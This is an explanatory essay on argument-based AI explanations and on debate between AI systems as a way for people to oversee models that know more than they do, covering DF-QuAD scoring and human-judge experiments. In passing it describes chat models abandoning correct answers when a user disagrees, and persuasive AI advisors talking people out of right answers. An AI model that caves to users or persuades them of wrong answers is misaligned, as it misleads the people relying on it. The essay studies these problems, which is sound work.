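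Groups seem to benefit from the same ability. In a puzzle called the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

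This puzzle suits groups unusually well, because anyone who hears the argument about the 7 can check it immediately. Group members also tend to start with different answers. But when one language model writes both sides of an argument, the two sides may contain the same mistake. For example, both could use an estimate of ten years for how long the tenant's carpet should last, when fifteen would be a better estimate.

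### Attacks, supports and scores

Researchers in computational argumentation represented disputes as diagrams long before language models existed. In such a diagram, called an argumentation framework, each argument is a point, and arrows show which arguments attack or support others. In a quantitative framework, each argument also has a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before anyone considers the other arguments.

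Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a language model to build the framework and ordinary software to reach the verdict. The method has three steps:

- The model writes one short argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
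- The model receives each argument again and estimates how likely it is to be valid, which becomes the base score. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
- A fixed rule combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The verdict is "true" if this is above 0.5.

Their main rule is called DF-QuAD. It first merges all the supporting arguments into one number, and all the attacking ones into another. For arguments with strengths *v*₁, *v*₂, …, the merged strength is

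1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…,

which is just *v*₁ when there is only one argument, and 0 when there are none. If the claim's base score is *b*, the merged support is *s* and the merged attack is *a*, then

- when *s* is larger, the final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*);
- when *a* is larger, it is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*);
- when they are equal, it stays at *b*.

The stronger side therefore moves the claim's score part of the way towards 1 or 0, and the gap between the two sides determines how far.

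Suppose the claim that the tenant owes £480 has a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporting argument is that the carpet was eight years into a ten-year life, and eight-tenths of £600 is £480. The attacking argument is that the carpet was worth only £120 when she ruined it. If the model gives the support an invented score of 0.8 and the attack one of 0.6, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the verdict is "true", which is wrong.

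### Contesting a step

The tenant can now see the supporting argument and object that she shouldn't be charged for years of wear she didn't cause. If she lowers that argument's score to 0.3, the attacking argument becomes the stronger one. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35, and the verdict changes to "false".

She could also leave the score unchanged and add an argument of her own. Suppose she attacks the support by pointing out that it would let someone ruin a brand-new carpet without paying for it, and gives this argument a score of 0.7. The rule works from the outermost arguments inwards, so it first reduces the support to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The claim then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.32.

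Freedman and colleagues call this property contestability, meaning that a user can challenge a step of the reasoning and have the conclusion change accordingly. They prove two guarantees for DF-QuAD. Raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, and neither does adding a new one. Making either change to the arguments against the claim never strengthens it. An attack on an attack counts as an argument on the claim's side.

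An ordinary chat offers no such guarantee, because the model may ignore a good objection or abandon a correct answer just because the user disagrees. But DF-QuAD responds to bad objections as predictably as to good ones. If the system had correctly concluded that the tenant owes £120, she could lower the supporting argument's score until the verdict changed. Contestability gives her control over the verdict, but it improves her judgement only if she can tell which step is wrong.

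### What the rule leaves unexplained

Anyone with a calculator can check how the scores produce the verdict. This part of the explanation is faithful by construction, because the software computes the verdict this way.

However, the arguments and the scores come from a language model. The tenant can see that the model gave an argument 0.8, but not why it chose 0.8 instead of 0.3. In her case, that choice decides the verdict. She also can't see any arguments the model left out. Readers of step-by-step reasoning are much worse at noticing omissions than contradictions, and a tidy diagram could make omissions even harder to notice.

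The accuracy results suggest that the unexplained part does much of the work. Freedman and colleagues tested several models on sets of 500 claims, half of them true. These are the results for the two most capable models with one argument on each side:

| Model and type of claim | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
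| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step general knowledge | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The method was about as accurate as asking the model for a direct answer when it started from the model's own estimate; the differences of two or three points could be chance. With a neutral starting score, only the arguments could affect the verdict, and accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than with a direct answer. The model's arguments were therefore a worse guide to the truth than its unexplained estimate, and starting from that estimate recovered most of the lost accuracy.

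An example in the paper shows how this can mislead a reader. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument has a score of 0.85, the attacking argument has 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.7, so it would have counted as true without either argument. A reader might still think the arguments had settled the matter.

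A fixed rule such as DF-QuAD does have an advantage over letting the model weigh the arguments itself, because it gives the same result whatever order the arguments come in. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well language models could rank the arguments in a debate, using a closely related rule as the standard. The models only partly reproduced that rule's rankings, and their performance depended heavily on the length of the debate and the order of the arguments.

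The scoring rule's own weakness is that it counts a repeated point as separate reasons. Suppose a support and an attack both score 0.6, leaving the claim at 0.5. If the model writes the same supporting point in three different ways, each scoring 0.6, the merged support rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94 and the claim to 0.67. A reader can, however, spot the repetition and delete the two extra versions.

Writing and scoring arguments also takes more computing. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tested a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, with and without a version of this method. With the method, the model used almost five times as many input tokens and three times as many output tokens. It scored slightly lower on one performance measure (0.861 against 0.878) and slightly higher on the other (0.974 against 0.958).

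In *ArgLLM-App*, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) turned the method into a website. Users type in a claim and see the framework as a diagram. They can change scores, add arguments, upload documents for the model to draw on, or write an objection in a chat box for the system to place in the diagram. The site stops at two layers of arguments to avoid overloading people, but at its largest setting the claim and each first-layer argument have four supporters and four attackers, which makes 8 arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second.

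The paper reports no user study, and Freedman and colleagues left human evaluation for later work, so neither paper shows whether people who use the method accept fewer wrong answers. Nor does either show whether lay users can find the faulty argument among several sound ones.

### Systems that argue with their users

Some researchers want models to argue with people routinely. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, imagine a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. When a doctor adds that the patient has another illness that makes the drug dangerous, the system re-evaluates the whole set of arguments and may recommend an alternative. Each argument would link to the passage it came from, so the doctor could check it.

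The doctor in this example has information that the system lacks, and knows that it matters. A lay user may have such information without realising its importance. A patient, for instance, might not think to mention a herbal remedy, so a question from the system would be more useful to her.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) makes questions central to its proposal. The title comes from "stochastic parrots", a well-known description of language models as programs that repeat likely text without understanding it. The researchers asked ChatGPT how a child could convince her parents to buy her a new smartphone, and it replied with a persuasion strategy without asking how old she was or why she wanted the phone.

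They then prompted three models to play four characters. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting beliefs, the Cynical parrot rebuts their arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. When the child explained that all her friends had new phones, the Cynical parrot asked whether wanting to fit in was her best argument. This exchange comes from a set of sample conversations, not an experiment. The researchers want the parrots to improve people's reasoning whether or not the parrots' own reasoning is good, so a user who needs a correct answer now might not get one.

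In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) prefer inquiry dialogues, in which both sides try to find out what is true and either may attack its own arguments. Most formal models of dialogue instead describe persuasion, in which each side defends its own claim. A language model following the rules of inquiry should look for the flaw in its £480 figure before the tenant does.

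The tenant most needs to see the rule behind the figure. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished the data behind a claim from the warrant, the general rule that leads from the data to the claim. In the carpet example, the data are correct but the warrant is wrong. Berman argues in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* that stating the warrant could help people reject a rule that seems implausible, or notice that a plausible rule doesn't fit the case in front of them.

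Berman built a chatbot that predicts whether people are introverted from their taste in music. If a user asks why, it mentions that the person likes high-energy music. If the user doesn't see the connection, it adds that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted. This linking rule, called a warrant, is faithful to how the chatbot made its prediction, because it comes directly from a simple statistical model in which each factor has its own fixed effect. A language model can write a warrant for any answer, but it may not have used that rule to reach the answer. Berman knew of no evidence that arguments of this kind improve people's decisions with AI.

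Some evidence suggests that turning explanations into questions helps people judge reasoning. In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 204 people judged whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. An invented example of a flawed statement is "One immigrant committed a crime, so immigrants commit crimes." The explanation would be that one case doesn't establish a general rule, and the question would be whether it does. People who saw questions recognised flawed statements better than people who saw explanations or got no help.

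People may have done better on flawed statements because they got better at telling them from sound ones, or just because they became more cautious. The system in this experiment was also always right, so the result can't show whether questions protect people from a system's mistakes.

### Effort and false balance

All these proposals require more effort from the user. A tenant might gladly read four arguments to save £360, but few people would do so to find out when a museum opens. Vasileiou and colleagues say it is an open question whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments takes longer than doing the work without it. They also want researchers to measure how much mental effort such a system takes and whether people make fewer errors with it, because current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, rather than exchanges with several turns. They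 name over-reliance as a further risk.

Another objection is that giving both sides can make a settled question look open. A model told to argue that Houston is the capital of Texas will still produce an argument, such as that Houston is the state's largest city. Accurate scores can correct this impression. If that argument scores 0.1 and the counter-argument that the state government sits in Austin scores 0.95, a claim that starts out neutral falls to 0.075. Freedman and colleagues also allow the model to give no argument when it has no convincing one. But a reader who sees one paragraph on each side may pay more attention to the layout than to the scores.

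In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw only one side, but those who already knew the answer seemed to do worse with both sides. Larger experiments on debate give a better idea of how often more people are persuaded to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

### Debates before human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

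Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, the advisor argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results for debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing one advisor. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, and debate again helped human judges.

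In both of these successes, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, so the debate gave the judge evidence as well as arguments. The results are therefore less relevant to a chatbot user who could look things up. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, though their judges were language models.

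More recent experiments used people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o advisor, all with access to references, and judged the claims again. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with an advisor.

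Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technical questions, such as whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight in the 1970s or only done exploratory research. About half the participants had a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as an advisor, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with an advisor.

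The number of people who changed their minds in each direction is more informative than the totals. For Rahman and colleagues' experiment, these percentages follow from the published figures:

| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one advisor | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
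| Carro and colleagues, one advisor | 20.0% | 22.5% |

A single advisor corrected about as many mistakes as a debate did but talked many more people out of right answers, so debate did better overall. Debate made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They couldn't have improved just by accepting less of what they were told, because both experiments made them choose between two opposed positions.

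The advisor, by contrast, persuaded people without helping them judge whether it was right. Before the conversation in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 62 per cent of people agreed with the advisor's position when it was right, and 39 per cent when it was wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 84 and 63 per cent. Both rose by more than 20 points, and the gap between them hardly changed.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the advisor raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. Among everyone who had read a debate, including people who later discussed it with others, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 74 per cent for those who were at least 75 per cent confident. Their confidence therefore gave some indication of their accuracy, although some of them were still too confident.

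Debate also misled some people, as critics of false balance would expect. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, among people who were at least 70 per cent sure of the right answer at the start, 13 per cent switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 27 per cent of those who had an advisor.

### How far the debate results reach

The 2026 experiment is small, with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the advisor group. Their final accuracy differed by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. Their changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, with a margin of about 17, so this difference is probably real but could be much smaller. People who started with a mistaken general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent accuracy, which is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

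The larger problem is that the advisor was wrong half the time, and few people would keep using a chatbot that unreliable. Rahman and colleagues found that people accepted 84 per cent of the advisor's right answers and 63 per cent of its wrong ones. If those rates held for an advisor that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would reach the right answer in about 79 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent after a debate. With an advisor that was right about 70 per cent of the time, they would do as well as after a debate.

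That calculation is rough, because people would probably respond differently to an advisor they knew to be reliable. But it shows the disadvantage of a debate, in which one of the two debaters is always wrong and the judge never learns which side the model would have chosen. Debate therefore makes most sense when the model is unreliable, when its developer suspects it of misleading people, or when wrongly accepting an answer would do far more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A chatbot could also give its answer and then argue against it, so that the judge still learns which side it chose, but these experiments didn't test that.

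Discussing a debate helped less than the experiments on group reasoning would suggest. Some of Carro and colleagues' participants talked in small groups after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Combining judgements without discussion looked more promising. When the researchers grouped participants' answers in threes afterwards and took each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Discussion may have helped so much with the card puzzle because one person could demonstrate the answer to the others, which is hard to do for a fact about aviation policy.

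A skilled argument for a wrong answer is dangerous mainly when nobody argues back. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* also selected advisors and debaters for how well they persuaded a judge, which in this part of the study was another language model. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisors did, because advisors arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. If this also holds for people, training chatbots to write explanations that users like could make one-sided explanations more dangerous.

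Carro and colleagues' results give a user who is short of time little reason to ask another language model to judge the debate for her. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The stronger models answered most of the questions correctly without the debates, so the tenant would have learned nearly as much by asking one of them directly.
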